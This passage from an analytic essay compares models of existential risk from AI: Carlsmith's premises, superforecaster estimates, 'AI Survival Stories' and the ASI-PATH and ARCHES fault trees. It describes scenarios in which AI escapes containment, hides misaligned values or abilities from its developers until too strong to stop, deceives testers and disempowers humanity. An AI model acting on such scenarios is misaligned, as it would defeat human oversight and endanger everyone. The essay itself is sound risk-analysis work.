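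Carlsmith replied that a lab head who saw a plan to kill everyone would do much more than order retraining, but was less sure about subtler signs. Some kinds of incompetence could also help, such as overreacting to small accidents with self-driving cars. Carlsmith also expects years of work with APS systems before they are most widely used, during which developers could try them in limited settings and withdraw them when problems appear. This delay would come mainly from bureaucracy, regulation and slow adoption, so it doesn't require labs to be especially responsible.

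Soares's main evidence on warning shots is Covid-19, which Soares calls a $10 trillion warning about pandemics. Soares predicted that the world would still not ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and has only a few academics behind it. AI companies have far more money and influence than those academics. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone stops it. Carlsmith thought such an event could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters.

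Soares agreed that a disaster like that might change the politics, but doubted it would happen, because an AI able to do so much damage could probably disempower humanity entirely. For very large disasters, he and Carlsmith disagree less about governments than about how quickly AI capabilities go from harmful to unstoppable. Carlsmith had some sympathy with Soares's argument, and was considering changing premise 5 to link trillion-dollar damage more closely to total disempowerment. Such a change may partly explain why Carlsmith's overall estimate later rose above 10%.

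Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly held back models in 2026, which is some evidence against Soares's picture. It doesn't refute the third example, in which a cautious team gives way because someone else has already deployed.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a second set of reviews. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) reported the results. Ten of the 21 superforecasters counted as AI experts. The forecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and others could join in. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023.

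| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Unsafe but attractive systems much easier to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
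| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. Multiplying their May medians for the first four gives about a 10% chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. The estimates differ much more on whether such a disaster would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gives this a 40% chance, while the superforecasters' median is 5%.

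That gap probably reflects more confidence in human correction, but a forecaster could also choose 5% because they doubt that an AI could defeat humanity even if governments were slow. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on premise 6 because he considers it substantially a question of ethics.

The medians also don't show how widely individual forecasts differed. Two superforecasters were certain of premise 3, that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. But for premise 4, that the unsafe systems would do great damage, one gave a probability of 0.001% and the other 100%.

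In separate questions, the group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. This is higher than the 1% partly because it assumes AGI exists and allows another 130 years for a catastrophe, during which labs would still have to behave well.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, because he found their written arguments not very persuasive and their record on long-range questions less proven. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that superforecasters and subject experts in a separate 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, which gives little reason to prefer either group. Accuracy on short-range questions is also weak evidence about who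 can predict the response to an unprecedented disaster.

### Bias from multiplying many steps

Soares thinks splitting the argument into six premises lowers the final probability. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each premise about 50%, six premises produce 1.6% and three produce 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, which makes Soares suspect that the format produced it. Soares's own quick estimates show a smaller drop, from 77% with three premises to 69% with six.

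Some superforecasters' answers are consistent with this worry. One gave a total probability of 15%, but their estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5%, with estimates that multiply to less than 0.01%. The gaps could also mean that these forecasters misread the conditional questions.

The bias matters especially for human choices, because the same strengths and weaknesses affect several premises. For example, suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. Premises 4 and 5 have probabilities of 90% and 70% in the incompetent world, and 40% and 10% in the competent one, which average to Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. But premise 5 applies only if premise 4 comes true, and a trillion-dollar disaster is evidence that the world is incompetent. Premise 5 should therefore have a probability of about 52%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 6.6%.

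Carlsmith accepts that people may be reluctant to give high probabilities, but says that a method with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith's example, from the exchange with Soares, is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon after be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, which anyone judging it ought to break into steps. If one underlying factor connects several steps, Carlsmith would make it a premise. For AI, an obvious candidate is general competence in government and industry.

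Carlsmith's shorter version still gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe. The report also restates both versions positively, as arguments that catastrophe will not happen, and these give about a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares thinks the positive versions do not help against the bias. Any one of their steps is enough for safety, so a person who answers 50% six times will put the chance of safety at 63 in 64. The positive wording may make people less inclined to treat low probabilities as the sceptical choice, but it does not change the arithmetic.

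### Asking what safety requires

Soares suggests pairing Carlsmith's argument, in which several things must go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, with one in which several things must go right for humanity to survive. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares uses these numbers only to illustrate the format and doesn't endorse them. The last requirement treats researchers' behaviour as a separate item, which none of Carlsmith's six premises does.

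Carlsmith answers that the estimate depends on whether all three conditions are necessary. Humanity might survive with less time, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity survived in 30% of the cases where at least one condition is missing, its overall chance of survival would be about 46%, twice the original figure. The positive argument therefore needs its own estimate of how often people succeed under bad conditions, which is as hard to judge as anything in the original.

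Eli Lifland, another reviewer, makes a related point about the number of developers. Six premises about failure encourage a reader to picture one dangerous system and ask whether it will get out of hand. Lifland would rather ask how the world could reach a stable position in which nobody releases one. This can change the estimate a good deal, because odds that could easily reassure a reader thinking about a single system get worse over many years. If the world has a 95% chance of avoiding a disastrous release each year, and the years are independent, its chance of avoiding one for twenty years is only 36%.

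Carlsmith agreed that this kind of stability matters and that the report could have said more about it, but resisted a broader study of good outcomes, which would also have to cover misuse and dangers unrelated to AI. That objection does not apply to Lifland's narrower question of what would keep every developer from releasing a disastrous system. The question does not require deciding what an ideal future looks like, and the answer would have to include rules, agreements or some technical means of protection.

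### Adding dates to the premises

An entry in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldview Contest challenged Carlsmith's calculation because it resembles a series of weighted coin flips and doesn't account for which events come first. The entry instead models a race between a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. Whichever comes first prevents the others.

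The figures come from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. Their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057 and their median date for solving alignment was 2060, so a model that uses only the medians puts alignment just after catastrophe. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment first. The new model draws dates from the range of answers thousands of times and counts how often each outcome comes first. With the probabilities for the separate steps unchanged, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI falls from 9.8% to 6.7%. Other disasters become more likely, which offsets part of this reduction, so humanity's overall chances improve by less.

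The added timing represents technical progress, and the main version leaves out human response almost entirely. The date when alignment is solved comes from the survey and doesn't change if an accident frightens governments or a race takes money away from safety research. The author acknowledges that neither this model nor Carlsmith's handles government funding decisions well. The model also assumes that the solution reduces the risk to zero once it exists. In practice, this means every developer adopts it, so the model can't represent a lab that ignores an expensive solution.

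A footnote describes a variant that comes closer to including governments. In it, the world can also be saved if a test reveals whether a system is aligned before anyone gives it a dangerous role, because the result might convince governments to ban unsafe systems. The estimated risk falls considerably further. But the variant assumes that a good enough test leads to a ban. Soares's first example, in which a lab sees the danger plainly and carries on, is a reason to doubt that assumption.

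Users can still explore one kind of choice by changing the date AI is invented. Moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, and each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though the author has little confidence in the yearly figure. The benefit depends on alignment research continuing during the delay. If much of the useful research requires studying advanced systems, as Carlsmith expects, delaying those systems would also delay the solution. The author suggests giving the deployment step its own dates, to study a pause that binds American companies but not their foreign rivals.

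## AI Survival Stories: a ban on AI as a route to survival

Soares and Lifland wanted estimates that start from what has to go right. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, takes roughly that approach. It lists the ways humanity could survive advanced AI and treats catastrophe as the failure of all of them. One is a worldwide ban on dangerous AI research, which the paper gives its own probability. Carlsmith's estimate includes the chance of a ban only as part of other premises, mainly 4 and 5.

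### Four survival stories

The argument for catastrophe has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
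- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a standard image in accident research. Each slice is a layer of protection with holes in it, and disaster can happen only if there is a path through the holes in all four.

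"Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival over a few thousand years. Humanity fails to survive if it dies out, if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. A world governed by AI systems counts as survival if people still run their own lives. Carlsmith would probably count that world as disempowerment, and his estimate stops at 2070, so the two sets of totals are not comparable.

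The ban layer covers what states do together, but individual labs' choices still affect the other layers. Alignment, for example, requires only that AI be indifferent to people. "AI Survival Stories" predicts that if a lab built such a system and it left for outer space, labs would go back to working on AI they could exploit. Oversight has a similar weakness, because developers with a perfectly controlled system would be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

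### What a permanent ban would take

"AI Survival Stories" counts a ban as a route to survival only if it lasts for thousands of years, so it looks for one that nobody would have reason to abandon. The mildest version allows existing systems and forbids more powerful ones, but the line between them would be fuzzy. A stricter version forbids all machine learning, and the strictest forbids artificial computation, perhaps by outlawing programming languages. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by controlling the specialised chips that large models need. A taboo like the one against human cloning might also help.

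The first of three main obstacles to a ban is disagreement about the danger. "AI Survival Stories" quotes a 2024 interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that industries had deferred to the state in the world wars because they understood there was an emergency. With AI, Amodei said, "We don't have clear and present danger." By late 2026 some people inside the leading labs wanted training to stop, but that is still far from an agreement between governments.

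Another obstacle to a ban is the incentive to build AI. It has obvious commercial uses, engineers enjoy making it more capable, and giving it up becomes harder as economies come to depend on it. Rivalry would remain a problem even if everyone accepted the danger. A state or company that wins the race collects large rewards and bears only part of the risk, and if one drops out, its rivals carry on.

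A ban would require decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate. If each of these had a 50% chance given the ones before it, a ban would have a 12.5% chance.

"AI Survival Stories" describes three ways a ban on AI could come about. Governments might decide on one after deliberation, whether for moral reasons or because the people in power fear that AI would displace them. AI systems might persuade humanity to stop developing AI, perhaps because they don't want more capable successors. Or accidents might frighten people into a ban.

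*AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh's reply to the paper, gives a reason to doubt the first of these. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm, but whether a policy meets that threshold depends on how many decisions they consider at once. Each release may add too little risk to seem alarming, even if a long series of them would be very dangerous, as in Lifland's example. Cappelen and colleagues replied that a government applying the principle properly would take into account that each year's development makes the next year's more likely, but they agreed with Vredenburgh about the politics.

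### Accidents that might provoke a ban

Accidents could help with two of the obstacles by convincing people that the danger is real and by giving rival governments an obvious thing to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused the harm.

Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen, and a large enough accident would leave nobody alive to impose one. For a ban to follow, people would also have to see that an AI system caused the accident and that engineers could not easily have fixed the fault. The US order against Fable 5 is consistent with the last condition, since the government lifted its controls once Anthropic had a filter for the reported technique.

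The historical record is mixed. Cappelen and colleagues say the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and note that the Three Mile Island accident held back nuclear power although it injured nobody. But governments have not banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year, or polluting devices in general, although air pollution kills about seven million a year. None of the successful examples has lasted close to a thousand years.

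If accidents can lead to a ban, safety work that prevents accidents can also make a ban less likely. In the paper's example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. "AI Survival Stories" does not conclude that people should allow accidents, since preventing one certainly saves its victims and may barely change the chance of a ban. It recommends "accident leveraging", which means working to turn any accident or near miss into a ban. It also says that the link between accidents and bans gives some reason to prefer liability after the fact to licensing before release, because licensing prevents more accidents.

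Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. Vredenburgh worries that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means. Cappelen and colleagues reply that leveraging an accident does not involve causing one, or allowing one in the morally relevant sense. This is a good defence of campaigning after a disaster, but a less convincing defence of a regulator who chooses weaker rules partly because they let more disasters happen.

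Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs to build a movement for a ban, because companies can't easily dismiss mass unemployment as a technical glitch and unions already know how to organise. The strategy might mean supporting faster automation at first, so that workers feel the shock at the same time. Cappelen and colleagues replied that labour unrest has usually delayed machines rather than stopped them, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also argued that faster automation would make economies more dependent on AI, and that angry workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy.

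### The calculation

"AI Survival Stories" calculates the overall risk by multiplying the probabilities that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. It does this with several sets of values, for imaginary people with different views. The last column, which is not in the paper, leaves out the ban.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk | Risk with no chance of a ban |
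|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and think the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must also give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of success to get the risk down to 5%. The AI results of 2026 make a technical plateau look less likely than it did when the paper came out, and a moderate optimist who now gives it no chance must double their risk estimate to 12.5%.

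Leonard Dung objects in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that the list may leave out ways to survive, such as a world where many superhuman AI systems keep one another in check, which would make the totals too high. *AI Survival Stories* accepts that its method gives an upper bound, but says the true figures are probably not much lower. A missing route would also make a ban less valuable. If an unlisted route had a 50% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, it would halve every figure in the last two columns, and so halve the difference a ban makes.

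### An illustration: raising only the ban

The pessimist gives each route a 10% chance if the earlier ones fail, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If the ban's chance alone rises to 50%, the risk falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36%.

"AI Survival Stories" examines the ways humanity could survive, and one of them is an agreement between states to ban AI, so a reader can change the probability of a ban separately from the others. Raising it from 10% to 50% reduces the risk much less for a reader who trusts the other layers than for one who doesn't. If each of the three other layers has a 50% chance of working, the risk falls from 11.25% to 6.25%.

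The ban's probability still combines several questions, including who decides. The paper's definition refers to "humanity", but a ban in Europe alone would leave the United States and China free to continue, as the authors point out in their response to critics. If a few governments could control the supply of advanced chips, they might be able to impose a ban on everyone else. Otherwise, every state capable of building dangerous AI would have to join and stay in. A reader who sees only "10%" cannot tell which of these very different political tasks it describes.

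The number also has no date, although a ban might become more likely after an accident and less likely as economies come to depend on AI. The ban must start before anyone builds a system that could destroy humanity, and it must last. With a 1% chance of collapse each year, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years.

A temporary ban therefore counts as a failure in this model, even if it saves humanity by giving researchers time. Sterri and Skjelbred use "ban" more broadly, to include moratoria that make alignment or oversight possible later. Suppose a twenty-year pause raised the pessimist's chances for alignment and oversight from 10% to 30% each. The risk would fall to about 40%, nearly as low as with a 50% chance of a permanent ban, but the ban's probability of success in the model would still be 10%. A pause could also lower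 the chances for alignment and oversight if the public came to distrust alignment research along with the rest of AI.

### Whether the routes are independent

"AI Survival Stories" describes the challenges facing its four stories as "structurally independent". Its formula doesn't require the stories themselves to be independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed. Anyone filling in the numbers has to estimate each probability on that assumption.

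Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that it is easy to overlook how earlier failures affect the chance of oversight. Some of the best oversight methods may rely on aligned AI, so they would be unavailable if alignment fails. Grossi therefore cuts the moderate optimist's chance of oversight from 50% to 25%, which raises the risk from 6.25% to 9.4%. Removing methods that rely on a ban raises the risk further, to 10.4%. These figures assume that the different kinds of oversight are equally likely, which Grossi admits is controversial. The correction also applies only to readers who chose 50% without considering what had already failed.

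Whether a ban succeeds may also depend on how hard alignment looks. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that without a ban it succeeds 70% of the time if easy and 10% if hard, or 40% on average. Suppose a ban also succeeds 40% of the time on average. Multiplying the two average failure rates gives a 36% chance that both fail. If governments can see how hard alignment is, a ban might succeed 60% of the time when alignment is hard and 20% when it is easy. The chance that both fail is then 30%.

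A ban that depends on accidents could also be less likely when alignment is hard, which is when humanity most needs one. This would happen if, as Carlsmith feared, the most dangerous systems give the least warning. Sterri and Skjelbred consider this possible lack of warning the biggest problem with waiting for accidents. If a ban has a 60% chance when alignment is easy and only 20% when it is hard, both layers fail 42% of the time.

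Attempting a ban can also change the later layers. Grossi imagines that a warning leads governments to cut AI research, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. People then understand it less well than they would have without the cuts, and their oversight methods are out of date. In a more speculative version, the AI learns from the record that humanity tried to prevent its existence and concludes that humanity is a threat.

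Someone choosing a strategy therefore needs to know the risk given that strategy, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The pessimist should favour a campaign that raises the chance of a ban from 10% to 50%, even if a failed campaign would reduce the chances of alignment and oversight to zero, because the risk would still fall from 66% to 45%. Someone who gives the other three layers a 50% chance each has more to lose from a failed campaign. If a campaign raised the chance of a ban from 10% to 30%, but its failure cut alignment and oversight to 35% each, the risk would rise from about 11% to 15%.

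## Tree models of how unsafe AI comes to be built and deployed

Unlike a single probability for a ban or a disastrous release, a tree model can show whose decisions are involved, because each node is a separate event that somebody might have prevented. The two main published trees are ASI-PATH and the one in ARCHES, a research agenda. ASI-PATH separates the choices of people trying to reduce the risk from the behaviour of everybody else, while ARCHES sorts disasters by what the developers knew and intended.

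### Six conditions for catastrophe

Barrett and Baum built ASI-PATH, the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model, for one kind of disaster. People create a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software, it produces more and more intelligent systems, and the result is a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The top of the fault tree is an AND gate joining two events: a superintelligence gains this advantage, and it acts unsafely. Each event has three conditions of its own, so six must hold for a catastrophe:

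- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The second, third and fourth conditions depend most on people, and the model breaks these down further. A seed AI could be a specialist in AI research, for example, or a computer emulation of a whole human brain. Containment can fail because nobody tries to contain the superintelligence or because it escapes. Developers could try to make its goals safe by mathematical proof before launch, by training the AI as it grows, or by some other method. Each method can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the developers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong.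 Each of these can happen before or during the AI's self-improvement, which gives 30 possible failures across the three methods.

### Decisions for the reader, chances for everyone else

ASI-PATH is also an influence diagram, with five decision nodes attached to the tree.

| Decision node | What somebody would do | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Stop or defund risky projects, or require containment | Every route to a seed AI, and whether developers use containment |
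| Encourage safety | Fund safety research and promote responsible norms | All 30 ways of failing to make goals safe |
| Enhance humans | Help people keep up with AI, perhaps through brain-computer interfaces | Slow takeoffs, in which people have time to respond |
| AI confinement | Build restrictions into the AI, or disconnect it from the world | Whether a superintelligence escapes |
| AI enforcement | Use some AI systems to stop others gaining a decisive advantage | Whether a superintelligence escapes |

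Barrett and Baum's model uses a chance node for whether developers build a superintelligence without containment. They suggest that developers might be unable to contain it, might think containment would not work, or might want it to gain a decisive advantage. Another chance node, "No attempt", covers developers who never try a given method of making goals safe. In both cases somebody makes a choice, but the model treats it the same way as a coding error.

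Barrett and Baum describe decision variables as those set by decisions that the model informs. The decision nodes therefore represent choices by whoever uses the model to reduce the risk, which could be a government, company, university, funder, campaign group or AI researcher. None of these could set all five nodes alone. A government can create a review board, but without a treaty the board may have no power over projects in other countries, and it may never hear of secret projects. Developers decide whether to use confinement, since they have to build it into the system.

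The diagram treats some of developers' choices as decisions and others as chance events. Confining an AI is a decision node and creating one without containment is a chance node, although a lab might make both choices at the same time. The division makes sense for an outside funder, who can pay for safety research but can only guess whether labs will use it. A lab planning its own project should redraw the "no attempt" and "no containment" nodes as decisions.

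### What the tree can do without numbers

ASI-PATH treats each event as either happening or not, without numerical probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating the parameters rigorously would take far more research. A reader can still use the tree to find which combinations of failures would be enough for a catastrophe and which early events to watch for, but not to estimate the overall risk or rank the five interventions. For example, an arrow from review boards to a type of project shows only that the boards could affect that type. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow for each type because the effects may differ. Boards might work well for AI partly modelled on the brain, which could require large dedicated projects, but badly for AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet.

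It can be unclear whether a choice raises or lowers risk. Creating a seed AI earlier might make its takeoff slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to design safe goals. A review board that delays every project would therefore allow more time to design safe goals, but could make takeoff faster and harder to contain. Judging which effect is larger requires numerical estimates.

Some of the logic is also unsettled. Barrett and Baum do not know whether safe goals require both good design before launch and good training afterwards, or just one of these, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". If design and training each fail half the time, independently, the attempt to give the AI safe goals fails 25% of the time when one success is enough and 75% when both are needed. The description of containment is also ambiguous, apparently by accident. Barrett and Baum first write that containment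 fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the measures for holding a superintelligence fail, and then restate this as both failing. The second reading makes more sense, because a contained superintelligence has no decisive advantage.

A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added numbers in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions, but for convenience set three of them to 100%: that superintelligence is possible, that somebody creates a seed AI, and that nothing deters it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed about the other three. Bostrom thinks an AI with bad values could hide them until it was too strong to stop, while Goertzel expects it to give itself away first, because a web of lies is hard to maintain. The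 risk estimate depended heavily on the weight given to each expert's judgement.

This version assumes that somebody creates a seed AI, so a review board cannot lower the risk by stopping projects. Human effort still affects the chance of containment. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI that is bad at deception can succeed if nobody is looking hard, and that close scrutiny can stop a skilled one. The probability that containment fails therefore depends on both the AI's skill at deception and how closely the lab chooses to watch it.

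A modeller who wants to add the review board back has to consider which projects it would stop. Suppose one project will produce a seed AI unless a board intervenes. There is a 60% chance that its developers use no containment, containment fails half the time when they do use it, and the AI's goals turn out unsafe half the time. The risk of an unsafe, uncontained AI is then 40%. A board that stops half of such projects at random cuts this to 20%. But secret projects are harder to find, and their developers may be the ones who skip containment. If the board stops every project that would have used containment and a sixth of the others, it still stops half of all projects, but the risk falls only to 25%.

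### What the development team knew

Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* for AI researchers, so their tree concerns the team that built the system. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if everyone agreed to try. A prepotent system is misaligned if humanity could not survive it. Such a system need not be superintelligent. It might copy itself and use up resources too fast for anyone to intervene, much as a virus can kill an animal without being smarter than it.

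ARCHES defines deployment to include the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent or misaligned, so the disaster can come long after the decision to release it. The tree starts from a deployment that humanity cannot survive, followed by four yes-or-no questions in order, and the first "yes" determines the outcome.

| Question | Outcome if yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Was no single team mainly responsible for developing the system? | Uncoordinated development | One group's system learns a crucial ability from another group's open-source algorithm |
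| Did the team fail to recognise that the system was or would become prepotent? | Unrecognised prepotence | The system gains abilities after release, or hides them from its developers |
| Did the team fail to recognise that it was or would become misaligned? | Unrecognised misalignment | A team that means to do good overestimates how safe its system is |
| Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? | Involuntary deployment | Staff release the system by mistake, hackers or soldiers take the code, or the system gets itself out |
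| (If every answer is no) | Voluntary deployment | The developers do not care about human survival, want to threaten an enemy, or have accepted a confused moral argument |

Each outcome needs a different remedy. Uncoordinated development resembles carbon emissions, because each group may see the combined danger and still have local reasons to continue. Critch and Krueger recommend trusted assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. Unrecognised prepotence and misalignment need better science, including ways to test a system that may be deceiving its testers. Security can prevent theft, but it would not stop a team that wants to deploy its own system, so society also needs some way to keep powerful systems from people who would misuse them.

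The order of the questions affects how the tree classifies a case. If a team never noticed that its system was prepotent, and thieves then released it, the tree classifies this as unrecognised prepotence, although better security would also have prevented it. This category also includes teams that never tried to assess their systems, so a lab that skipped the tests to save money is grouped with one whose careful tests gave the wrong answer, even though the first lab made a choice that a regulator could punish.

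In Carlsmith's account, a lab can suspect that its system is misaligned and release it anyway. This deliberate gamble is harder to place in the tree, because the lab has neither recognised the misalignment nor entirely missed it. Critch and Krueger attribute voluntary deployment to "misguided persons", and none of their three examples is an ordinary company under commercial pressure. A user of the tree would have to decide how much suspicion counts as recognition, and a low threshold would move many cases from error to deliberate deployment.

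### How races feed the five outcomes

Critch and Krueger call these five outcomes Tier 1. Their Tier 2 is a list of social conditions that make these outcomes more likely, and they do not claim that the list is complete.

An unsafe race makes all five more likely. Development is less likely to be coordinated, and teams that move resources from safety to capabilities are more likely to miss signs that their systems are prepotent or misaligned. Security is hard to set up in a hurry, so accidents and thefts become more likely. A military or terrorist group in the race might deliberately deploy a dangerous system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its rivals.

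The other conditions in Tier 2 develop more slowly. AI could displace people from the economy, people could lose physical and mental abilities by relying on it, or public discussion of the danger could become too politicised or alarmist to be useful. Economic displacement leads to uncoordinated development. If companies run entirely by AI could supply one another with everything from raw materials to finished goods, people would have nothing left to bargain with. The machine economy as a whole could then become prepotent, even though no single team had built it.

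The links between the tiers show what makes an outcome more likely, but not by how much. Critch and Krueger give no probability that a race will happen, or that a racing team will miss a danger, and they expressly avoid predicting whether humanity will take adequate precautions. The tree covers every case, however labs behave, because its last outcome includes whatever the four questions leave over.

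A classification can cover every case without being useful. *TASRA* (2023), a later taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, gives the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Its own tree sorts them by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. It has a separate category for states' use of AI in war or law enforcement. In the ARCHES tree, by contrast, a government can develop a dangerous system or steal one, but none of the four questions concerns a government's decision to regulate. That tree therefore has no place for the US order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

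### The October 2026 failure-mode analysis

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is a more recent account of how safeguards could fail. Engineers use failure-mode analysis to list the ways something can go wrong, and they usually score how likely and how detectable each one is. The paper uses the term more loosely and gives no scores or probability of extinction.

They distinguish four pathways: an AI with the wrong objectives acting on its own, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment. Human decisions enter mainly as conditions surrounding the AI. The risk score for competitive deployment, for example, is

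*ρ* = *f*(*C*, *X*, *D*, *W*),

where *C* is the AI's capability, *X* its access to the outside world, *D* the competitive pressure to deploy it and *W* the weakness of safeguards, including governance. For organisational failure, *O*, the organisation's vulnerability, replaces *D*. None of these factors has a scale, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave the function *f* unspecified, so the equation is really a list of things to investigate.

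This describes choice more vaguely than either of the older trees, because *D* doesn't identify anyone who could act differently. Sienicki and Sienicki also accept that competition can weaken safeguards, so someone who scored *D* and *W* separately might count the same pressure twice. Their prose, which is more specific than their equations, describes an organisation that recognises a risk and deploys anyway because it expects its competitors to proceed. This is the case missing from Critch and Krueger's examples of voluntary deployment, but Sienicki and Sienicki don't work out when an organisation would do this.

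ARCHES ends at deployment, because by definition nobody can undo a prepotent system's effects, and ASI-PATH mostly leaves out containment by the rest of society. Sienicki and Sienicki say more about what happens after a release. They consider an organisation that has the legal authority and physical access to switch off a dangerous system, but keeps it running because essential services such as finance or medicine depend on it. Whether the organisation can switch it off without disrupting those services depends on earlier decisions to keep a backup and staff who can work without the AI. They also warn that several safety checks can fail together if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption.

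Their treatment of recovery is also more careful. Let *p* be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. Let *r* be the probability of reaching one of these outcomes without such a catastrophe, perhaps because people gradually hand over control. Total existential risk is

*p*(1 − *Q*) + *r*.

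A policy can lower *Q* and still make the world safer. Suppose *p* is 10%, *Q* is 80% and *r* is 1%, which gives a total risk of 3%. Ten futures in every 100 then contain a catastrophe, and humanity recovers in eight of them. If new safety rules prevent six of the eight recoverable catastrophes and one of the other two, three catastrophes remain, and humanity recovers from two of them. *Q* falls from 80% to 67%, but the total risk also falls, from 3% to 2%. Neither older tree can show this effect, because neither includes recovery.

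### Who could have stopped it, and how rivals respond

Trees are most useful for identifying people who could have prevented a disaster. If a superintelligence escaped because of weak confinement, a reader of ASI-PATH could trace the failure to the developers who designed the confinement and to a review board that could have stopped the project. An investigator using ARCHES would examine a lab's security after a theft and its testing after a danger went unrecognised. A regulator could use either tree to assign duties before anything went wrong, without needing probabilities. Several people may have been able to prevent the same disaster, because blocking any one event under an AND gate is enough.

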